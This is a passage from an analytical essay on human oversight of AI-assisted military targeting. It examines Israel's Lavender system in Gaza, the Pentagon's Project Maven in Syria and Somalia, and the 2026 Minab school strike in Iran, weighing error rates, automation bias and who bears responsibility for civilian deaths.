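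The officers' testimony has weaknesses too. Some of the most damaging details come from one or two people, and the sources disagree about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but the army reportedly did not approve the wholesale use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks in. Still, several officers described killings they had taken part in, and they had little obvious reason to make themselves look worse.

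The film *NAZA* adds less confirmation than its 24 witnesses suggest. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses discuss many different subjects, with one describing an AI system that identifies Hamas operatives. It also objects that the filmmakers did not ask the army to respond before release. The army says that the interviewees usually knew only the early, intelligence stages of targeting, and that the film largely leaves out the planners, lawyers and commanders who came later. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some interviewees had worked on final authorisation, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article hostile to the film.

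The early stages matter most for catching mistaken identity, though, because a lawyer working from the finished file is unlikely to discover that a man listed as a militant is a plumber.

### What an error rate of 10 percent means

If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list would have included about 3,700 people who were not militants. That is quite accurate for sorting a whole population, since Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Ordinary accuracy figures can mislead here, because a system that was right about 90 percent of all residents would have wrongly marked well over 200,000 people.

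The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give the error rate a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The army also took the sample at a single point in time, and the 37,000 figure was a peak, which B. connected with how low the army had set its threshold. The error rate may have been higher at that peak than when the army took the sample.

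It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine writes in one place that they confirmed an "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that 10 percent of the people marked were not in its military wing. A Hamas police officer, for example, would be affiliated with Hamas but not in its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the people who trained the software, they would have counted its mistakes as correct.

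Nobody has published how many of the people on the list the army attacked, so 3,700 should not be read as a number of deaths. Ben Daniel (2026) reports in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and that Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 the month before. Neither total shows how many deaths came from strikes that began with Lavender.

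Mistaken identity may account for only a small part of the civilian deaths. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses and had misidentified the man in ten of them, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. The ten mistaken strikes would account for 110 of those civilians (the ten men and the 100 people living with them). The other 900 would die in strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly.

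In this example, a reviewer who caught every mistake would prevent only about 11 percent of the civilian deaths. The rest result from the decisions to attack men in their homes and to accept ten civilian deaths for each of them. The example assumes that everyone in the house dies, and real households varied. But if the officers are right about how many civilian deaths were permitted, those limits probably mattered much more than Lavender's error rate.

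### What a reviewer can find out in 20 seconds

The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was almost certainly a mistake. The officers said that, apart from a separate estimate of civilian harm, reviewers only had to check that the target was a man before approving a strike on a junior militant's home. B. said it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

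Checking that a target is male can catch the error when a militant has given his phone to his wife. It doesn't help when he has given it to his son or brother, and B. said that these cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes. Nor does it help when Lavender wrongly marks a male police officer, a militant's male relative, or a man who shares a militant's name and nickname. Twenty seconds might be long enough to notice a child's voice, but one source said that a person did not have to be over 17 to be marked.

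Reviewers who check only whether a target is male will not catch any wrongly marked men, however conscientious they are. The share of errors they catch therefore can't exceed the share of wrongly marked people who are women. If women made up 20 percent of the 3,700 people wrongly marked, perfect reviewers would remove the 740 women and approve the 2,960 men. The usual remedies for automation bias, such as training people to concentrate or holding them accountable for accuracy, would achieve nothing here unless the army also changed what it asked reviewers to do.

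A useful check would have required finding out who was using the phone now and what else connected him to Hamas. Before the war, officers checked each person they proposed to kill at length in this way, but the list then contained only a few dozen senior figures. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each takes 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. The army may not have had 100 analysts to spare in October 2023, and an hour may be too little for a hard case. But the calculation suggests that the army chose brief checks to strike quickly, and could have chosen longer ones if it had been willing to strike fewer people or wait.

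One of the officers defended the choice by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every target, so it makes sense to examine senior commanders carefully and accept some mistakes about junior ones. But the army gains less from killing a junior militant, so there is less to justify the risk of killing the wrong man and his family.

### Biased reviewers or a policy of minimal review

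*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), an article about automation bias, treats Lavender and the American strike on a school in Minab as cases of people relying too much on AI. Some of the testimony fits this view. B. said that officers at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, then stopped checking because it was right most of the time.

Jovchevski and colleagues disagree with Downey, who also called the case automation bias in a 2025 work. To the extent that reviewers had no time to verify a name or act on what they found, their definition attributes the deaths to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than to automation bias.

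The officers' knowledge of the error rate supports this view at least as well as their lack of time does. They knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong, and one said, "Mistakes were treated statistically". If the sample was sound, they knew fairly accurately how often Lavender failed, and the army had decided to accept those failures.

We can tell the two explanations apart by imagining the most careful officer in the army in B.'s place. She would make far fewer mistakes if B.'s own bias caused them, but nearly as many if the policy did, because she would either listen for a man's voice as instructed or fall behind while her superiors demanded more names. B.'s description of the pressure ("They really shouted at us") makes the second outcome more likely.

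However, Jovchevski and colleagues' argument depends on a condition that the testimony only partly establishes. The officers said that the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence, not that it prevented them from doing so. B. said that 20 seconds was what he would "invest" in a target. A reviewer with time and access to the file could have looked further. If he did not bother, he showed weak automation bias and is partly to blame for what he missed. The army would still have encouraged his carelessness by telling him that he did not need to look further.

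Bias may also have affected the people who made the policy. They concluded from one sample that officers could stop checking, then reportedly kept using the lists while the threshold and the definition of an operative changed. If they believed the 90 percent accuracy rate still applied, they trusted the system too much, but they are harder to excuse if they knew it didn't or never asked.

### Responsibility for the pace and the permitted harm

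People other than the reviewer decided where to set the threshold, how little to check, whether to bomb men at home and how many civilians could die with them. They had more than 20 seconds to think about these decisions and, according to the officers, knew the result of the sample. They therefore meet the conditions of control and knowledge much better than the reviewer does. They could not tell which names were wrong, but that is a poor excuse, just as it would be for a manufacturer who sold brakes knowing that one set in ten would fail to say that he did not know which cars would crash.

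They were also in a better position to see the total harm. Each approval can look reasonable to a reviewer, since the man is probably a militant and the expected deaths are within the limit. Only someone who looks at the whole list can see that approving it will kill thousands of innocent people. Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war have the same weakness, because they are applied to one attack at a time, which reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army produces targets by the thousand.

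The pressure for speed seems to have come from the top. According to a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, cited by Ben Daniel, the head of the army told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When he heard that the army did not have that many approved targets, he said, "I don't care about targets", and told it to bring down buildings. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

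The people lower down still had choices. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen, and he later thought it a serious decision. Even a reviewer who could not save any particular man knew what kind of process he was taking part in, and he could have objected or asked for other work, though he might have suffered for it. But an inquiry that punished only the reviewer for failing to verify a name would come close to making him a moral crumple zone.

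If the army's directives required an independent examination, as it says, reviewers who only listened for a man's voice broke the rules and deserve more of the blame. But their commanders could hardly have missed a practice that many officers repeated dozens of times a day. Commanders who know that their staff are ignoring a safeguard, and still ask for more targets, share responsibility for its failure.

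Defenders of Lavender object that critics compare it with a careful review that was never possible. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, calls the system "an inevitable appurtenance" of the war. As Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises her case, Israel had more than 240 hostages in Gaza, threats on several other fronts and allies pressing for a shorter campaign. With human checks alone, it might have turned to cruder methods of attack. Netanyahu's reported instruction to bring down buildings makes this plausible. One of the six officers also thought bombing junior militants was more ethical than toppling evacuated tower blocks as a deterrent.

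B. gave another defence, which resembles Arkin's case for calmer machines. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he added that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." A grieving soldier might make more mistakes about each target and still kill fewer people, because he could not find thousands of targets. Ben Daniel thinks that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means by finding targets on that scale.

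Pfaff's claim that reliance leads people into errors they would otherwise avoid is hard to test in Gaza, because the answer depends on what the government would have ordered without the software. Lavender almost certainly produced many more wrongful approvals than the army's old procedure would have, since that procedure could not have handled tens of thousands of names. But it may have produced fewer than bombing whole districts without looking for individuals. The people who could say what the government would have ordered have strong reasons to answer in their own favour.

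Investigations after the strikes could have shown how often the army was wrong. The army says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, including some that killed civilians unintentionally, and has learned from them. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's summary of Ben Daniel's essay, puts the number of cases examined by August 2026 at about 150, out of tens of thousands of strikes. It also reports that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software had marked them. If that is true, the records would show Lavender to be right every time, and a reviewer who had mistakenly approved the killing of a man carrying his brother's old phone would never learn of the mistake.

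## Early American use of Maven in Syria and Somalia

Outsiders have looked for mistakes that the American military's own records of its early use of AI might not show. Reporters interviewed the survivor of a 2019 attack in Syria, and Airwars compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after the Pentagon sent AI there. Both cases involve Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Maven Smart System.

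### From drone video to a map of targets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, because reporters cannot get the programme's records through freedom-of-information requests.

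The programme began with *computer vision*, software trained on labelled images to pick out objects, such as people and vehicles, in new images. An early demonstration model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. An analyst can learn from such software that something on a road looks like a van, but not who is driving it or why.

*Maven's dawn*, an Airwars article by Shabibi (2026), reports from Manson's book that the military introduced the models in December 2017 in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. The special forces there found the software useless and disconnected it. It "may as well have been in a closet", Manson writes (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*). With a contractor's help, they later found some uses for it. During one raid, an algorithm picked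 out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of its detections were still wrong.

Software with that error rate can be useful if people can quickly dismiss the false detections and the correct ones include a gunman they had missed. But the operators at first stopped using the software because they had seen it fail, which is the opposite of automation bias.

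Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. She adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. If she means that mistakes would mostly hurt Somalis, the people testing the software faced a moral hazard. But she may only mean that a failed mission in Somalia would have done less damage to American plans.

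The Maven Smart System came later and does much more. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack. Palantir built the map. Google, which had supplied some of the early algorithms, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The system now combines about 179 streams of data, including intercepted signals as well as video. The Army didn't begin testing it for targeting until 2020. The Syrian and Somali cases concern the earlier image recognition, which most units displayed on the screens they already used to watch drone video.

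As the technology improved, some users became much more willing to accept its output. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Pfaff predicted that people would rely more on such systems as they improved, and the contrast with the disconnected software in Somalia fits his prediction. The officer's speed does not show how many of the detections he accepted were wrong.

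### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019 American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

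The claim that Maven found the vehicle rests on Manson's book, which appeared seven years after the raid. Most of what is known about the men comes from Barakat, who told NPR that all three were civilians. NPR's later investigation, carried by Michigan Public (2023), reports that they worked as labourers at an olive press and that Barakat's friends were driving him home. The shortest route ran through Barisha, and Barakat said they knew nothing about al-Baghdadi or the American troops.

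The Pentagon concluded that they were combatants. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days afterwards that militants from outside Islamic State had headed there. He said the van showed "hostile intent" and drove towards the American troops before they destroyed it. A formerly classified document that NPR published adds that the military had seen secondary explosions from the van and inferred that it carried weapons. Common Dreams calls this untrue and notes that the Pentagon made a similar claim about a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, and nine of his relatives. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR's investigation but, Shabibi writes, never released the results.

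The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but if Barakat is telling the truth, the attack was still a mistake. Whether the men in the vehicle were coming to fight or going home from work was a separate judgment. McKenzie took their driving towards the troops as hostile intent, but Barakat's route home would have looked the same from the air.

Better detection can even increase the number of mistaken attacks on civilians. Suppose that ten vehicles carrying civilians pass near American raids. Observers notice six, and software detects all ten. If commanders wrongly judge half of the vehicles they hear about to be hostile, they attack three without the software and five with it. The same software could save soldiers' lives if it also detected a vehicle carrying fighters that observers had missed. But unless commanders also get better at judging who is inside, they will attack more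 civilians because they know about more vehicles.

Barisha therefore does not clearly fit Pfaff's argument. The commander might never have faced the decision without Maven, so he may well have ordered an attack that he otherwise would not have. But nobody has reported that the software labelled the van hostile or recommended attacking it. He may have taken the alert itself as a sign of danger, which would be closer to automation bias, but no public account describes what he saw or was told.

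His best excuse is lack of time. The van was about 300 metres from the compound, and at 40 kilometres an hour it would have covered that distance in 27 seconds. He is harder to excuse if he had several minutes, or if he could have blocked the road or fired a warning shot. The officials who later examined Barakat's claim were not in the middle of a raid, so they don't have this excuse if they dismissed good evidence.

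### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. The headline of The Intercept's article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gives the order of events correctly, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the deaths. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in December 2017. The last row below is derived from the first two.

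| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

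The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The reported rates imply that about 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before Maven, and at least 31 of 153 did afterwards. If the strikes were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in that share runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

The analysis does not show which strikes used AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and the total number of Maven-assisted strikes is classified. The Intercept itself says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible. Maven arrived in December 2017, but people may not have relied on it until some time later. The operators at Baledogle disconnected the software at first, so some of the strikes in the second column probably took place while it was off.

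### What else changed in Somalia

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces there had to be nearly certain before a strike that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and made each one riskier, even without Maven. According to The Intercept (2019), a 2019 Amnesty International report concluded that looser rules had allowed fatal misidentifications, though U.S. Africa Command rejected all of its findings.

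The number of strikes rose sharply under Trump. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Trump's first four. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so if it worked, some of the extra strikes, and the civilian deaths they caused, would be results of using it. Looking only at deaths per strike would miss that effect. The published data cannot separate the strikes that Maven made possible from those that the new rules would have allowed anyway.

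Casualty recording also changed in spring 2019, more than a year into the second period, when Airwars took over the monitoring of Somalia from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Airwars's review of the records since 2007 found 204 declared American attacks, 40 percent more than the Bureau's estimate, according to The Intercept (2020). The review covered old and new strikes, so it probably corrected some of the undercounting in both periods. Recent deaths may still have been easier to document than those from three or four years earlier, which would exaggerate the increase.

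Even a minimum count can include deaths that are not well established. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that American forces have confirmed or that Airwars considers reasonably well sourced. The minimums for the four years around Maven's arrival add up to 104, more than the low estimate of 91 for the whole period, so the comparison apparently includes incidents with weaker evidence. American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign. Their figure is probably much too low, but the gap shows how much any estimate depends on which reports the people counting accept.

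In 2018, after Maven's arrival, a missile hit a vehicle near El Buur, and the American military announced that it had killed five "terrorists". The dead included a 22-year-old woman, Luul, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. According to 1619 Education, the military's own review found that analysts felt pressure to carry out the strike quickly and disagreed about who was in the vehicle and how many passengers there were. The review nevertheless found that the analysts had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

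These accounts of El Buur do not mention Maven, and haste and loose procedures seem enough to explain the deaths. Software that could reliably count passengers and recognise a child might have prevented them. But if the early software had marked the vehicle correctly and nothing more, the analysts would still have disagreed about the people inside.

### The evidence for greater precision

Supporters of Maven say that AI protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" and helps the American military win wars in a "precise" way. One member of the Maven team blamed the Kabul deaths on Google's resistance to the project, arguing that the civilians would have lived if Maven's AI had been on the military's drone feeds sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack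 in 2011, argued, much as Arkin does, that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

These claims are plausible for some kinds of error. The Kabul strike, which killed seven children, might have been stopped if software had detected them before the drone fired. But better vehicle recognition would not have shown that Ahmadi was an aid worker. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

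The published accuracy figures are low. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. The Intercept does not say that these figures apply to Somalia, where the developers had thousands of hours of local footage to train on. Later Defense Department data put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Air Force Times reports that a different targeting AI, developed by the Air Force, was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while its confidence rating was 90 percent, so an officer who relied on that rating would greatly underestimate how often the system was wrong.

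These tests measure how well software recognises objects, so even a high score would not settle whether AI spares civilians. An army could correctly identify every rocket launcher in a town and still kill the families living next to them. Speed is a separate issue from accuracy. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) includes remarks in which Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, praised AI's role in the 2026 Iran war and spoke of making service members 50 times more productive than the enemy. That could mean working more carefully on each target or hitting many more targets, and his own example was hitting more targets with fewer people.

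The military has publicly linked Maven to particular strikes at least once. After American strikes in Iraq in 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. According to local reports, the strikes killed up to three civilians. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian death, and Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death does not show that Maven made a mistake, since he may have been near a target that the software had identified correctly.

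The Pentagon could use its own records to test the claim that Maven made strikes more precise. It would compare civilian deaths in strikes where analysts used Maven with deaths in strikes where they did not, in the same area and under the same rules. The comparison could still understate Maven's precision if commanders used it mostly for hurried attacks on moving vehicles, where it is hardest to tell who is inside.

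## The strike on the Minab school and the false report about a Chinese ship

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners mistook the school for a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps because a Pentagon database still listed it as one.

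Officials have been open about Maven's general role in the Iran war, though outsiders can only guess which strikes in Somalia used it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. No published source shows that AI chose the school. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their explanation changed between March and September.

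### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the Guard's naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were added, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt. New walls separating the site from the base seem to have been complete by 2017, and a commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and rows for school assembly. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others were local children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

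The American record of the site stayed the same. The Pentagon's official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering updates by hand. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a separate tool that had no link to MIDB, according to a Bloomberg report of June 2026, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). People reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, and none of them corrected the database.

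It is less clear what the targeting staff could see. They reportedly used satellite images about seven years old, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that the images did not show the school. But images from seven years before the attack would date from about 2019, when the painted walls and the pitch were already there. Perhaps the images were older or less sharp than the reports suggest. If not, the school was visible in them and nobody recognised it, which would be much harder to excuse.

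Out-of-date records had been a problem before. In the mid-2010s some American data on targets in Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update their critical information about targets there. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for MIDB, had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. It had not made Iran's navy a top priority, and records that had mattered little for years suddenly became important when the war began.

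In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Bloomberg's fullest account of what followed is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which the Los Angeles Times carried in September. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. The Minab site, still classified as a Guard facility, went into Maven with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. It is unclear how much of that recommendation came from the software's ranking and how much from planners who already wanted to hit the Guard's navy.

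In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists and judge how each target would serve the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. Intelligence and imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site as usual. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in its classification as a military site remained high at every stage.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The provincial governor said the missiles struck the school at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in March. It was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week, and families were racing back to fetch their children, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

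### How many people died

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200. The prosecutor's figures below come from *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Those of Iranian state media and Amnesty International come from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

| Who gave the figure | Toll |
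|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, March | At least 175 dead, most of them young children |
| The prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 dead, including 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Amnesty International | 156 dead, including 120 children |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 dead, including at least 123 children |

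The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic, and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but this count includes more boys than girls. The total is lower than the figure Iran's ambassador had given a few weeks earlier, which makes it somewhat more credible, because an official who wanted to exaggerate would be unlikely to lower the number. Amnesty's identical total may repeat the prosecutor's, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

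The figure of "more than 200" in the articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth includes both the dead and the injured (Mother Jones, *Hegseth lashes out at impeachment push, accuses critics of "sabotage"*, 2026).

### From human error to trust in Maven

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators had also examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials said this was unlikely and described the strike as the result of a common human error in war.

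A week later, Albergotti (2026) gave a similar explanation in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who study satellite photographs and build lists of targets years before a war. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human team. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

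Albergotti's account of normal procedure suggests why software did not catch the error. Reviewers check the targets in the last day or two before an attack, and if they notice something odd, they can have computer vision compare old and new images in detail. So a person had to suspect a change before the software would look for one, and reviewers who had only old pictures had little reason to suspect anything.

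According to Straight Arrow News, three sources told CNN for a July report that the Pentagon's targeting systems had carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Straight Arrow News article opens by saying that the warnings concerned the school's site, but its details refer only to some records. If the school's own record carried a warning, the commanders who approved the strike went ahead despite a specific doubt. Otherwise, they knew only that the database was unreliable in general.

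In September the officials who spoke to Bloomberg did blame overreliance on AI. They said some people at Central Command had expected the AI in Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users often come to understand tools like Maven differently from what the contract specifies.

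The explanations from March and September can both be true. In March officials were asking whether software had produced the wrong label, and it probably hadn't, since people had classified the site long before Maven existed. In September they described people who may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, which would be an omission error. Palantir's reply is compatible with this too, because a system that wasn't built to find stale records can work exactly as designed while its users are reassured when it gives no warning.

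CNN's account is harder to fit with Bloomberg's. A commander who saw a warning that a record was out of date and approved the strike anyway was overruling the machine, not trusting it too much. Perhaps the warnings were in the databases but did not show up clearly in Maven, so the staff using it never saw them. Or perhaps some people ignored warnings while others assumed there would be a warning if anything was wrong. The investigation may have established what happened, but the public cannot tell.

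Everyone involved also has a reason to prefer one version. Officers who approved a wrong target look better if they had been led to think software would catch the mistake. Palantir looks better if the fault lies in the data, and people who favour military AI would rather blame human analysts. The officials in September had taken part in a long investigation, whereas the findings in March were preliminary. But the officials said they could not share everything they knew, and nobody outside the Pentagon can check what they chose to share.

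The Pentagon has done little to clear this up. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. Even if the Guard did keep missiles next door, that would explain why the United States attacked the base, but not why it aimed at the school, which had its own walls and entrances.

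In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carried the story, notes that draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the report's release. A United Nations mission had concluded in September that the strike may have been a war crime. At a press conference on 10 November Hegseth called it a lie that the American military targets civilians, according to The National's *Pentagon chief Hegseth says impeachment effort is a 'farce'* (2026). His denial did not answer the charge of carelessness, because the military could have failed to check the target without intending to hit children.

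By 22 November the Pentagon had not said why it struck the school, according to a Russian news summary of reporting by The Atlantic. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate the administration's handling of the war once they control Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*.

### Would it have happened without Maven?

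The officials described many small failures, none of them decisive on its own. The most notable were bad data, haste, misplaced confidence in the software, and cuts to the staff who look for risks to civilians. Some of these failures had much more to do with Maven than others.

The bad data came from people rather than Maven. They had classified the site as military and failed to correct the record after 2019. An army without AI could have bombed the school in Minab because of the same outdated record. In a very similar case in 1999, which involved no AI, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the American airstrike killed three people.

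Maven may have contributed more to the haste. The administration ordered an overwhelming attack, and because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. But leaders can demand that many targets only if their staff can prepare them, and software that cuts hours of work to minutes makes the demand look reasonable. Defense One (2026) argued soon after the strike that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can check its steps.

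If the planners could have prepared only 400 targets for the first day without Maven, the Minab site might well still have been among them, because the Guard's navy was such a high priority. But if they had left it for the second day, the missiles would probably have hit an empty building, because parents were already collecting their children within an hour of the first bombs. Maven could therefore have led to the massacre by bringing the strike forward, even if it didn't change what anyone thought the building was. This is speculation, and it depends on how high the site ranked.

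Haste also seems a poor excuse for ignoring warnings about old records. Updating thousands of records takes a long time, as the effort on North Korea showed, but planners can quickly take a doubtful target off the first day's list. If 100 of the 1,000 records carried a warning, the planners could have postponed those and still attacked 900 targets. Some of the postponed sites would have been real threats, and a missile battery left alone on the first day might have killed Americans. Planners could reasonably have made exceptions for such sites, but it is hard to see why a building on the edge of a naval base would have needed one.

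Only the misplaced confidence that software would catch a mistake depends directly on Maven. Without Maven, some of the staff might have looked for recent pictures themselves. Others might have assumed that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already looked, as the planners did with the CIA in 1999. People under pressure often assume that the checking has already been done, whether by other people or by software.

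The claim that some personnel trusted Maven to flag stale data fits Pfaff's argument best, but it also has the thinnest evidence. It rests on anonymous officials who spoke of "some" personnel and may not have meant the people who reviewed the school. Even if those reviewers did trust Maven to do this, how much they are to blame would depend on where they got the idea. If an officer's trainers told her that Maven checks the age of intelligence, her mistake was reasonable. If she merely assumed it and could easily have looked at a recent image, she showed weak automation bias and is at least partly at fault. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions for rechecking old intelligence, which may suggest that the system had not been doing what some users thought it did.

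Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, reducing their staff by about 90 percent. These cuts were not directly related to Maven. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials attributed the missing review partly to the lack of staff and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were optional but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilian buildings around a target.

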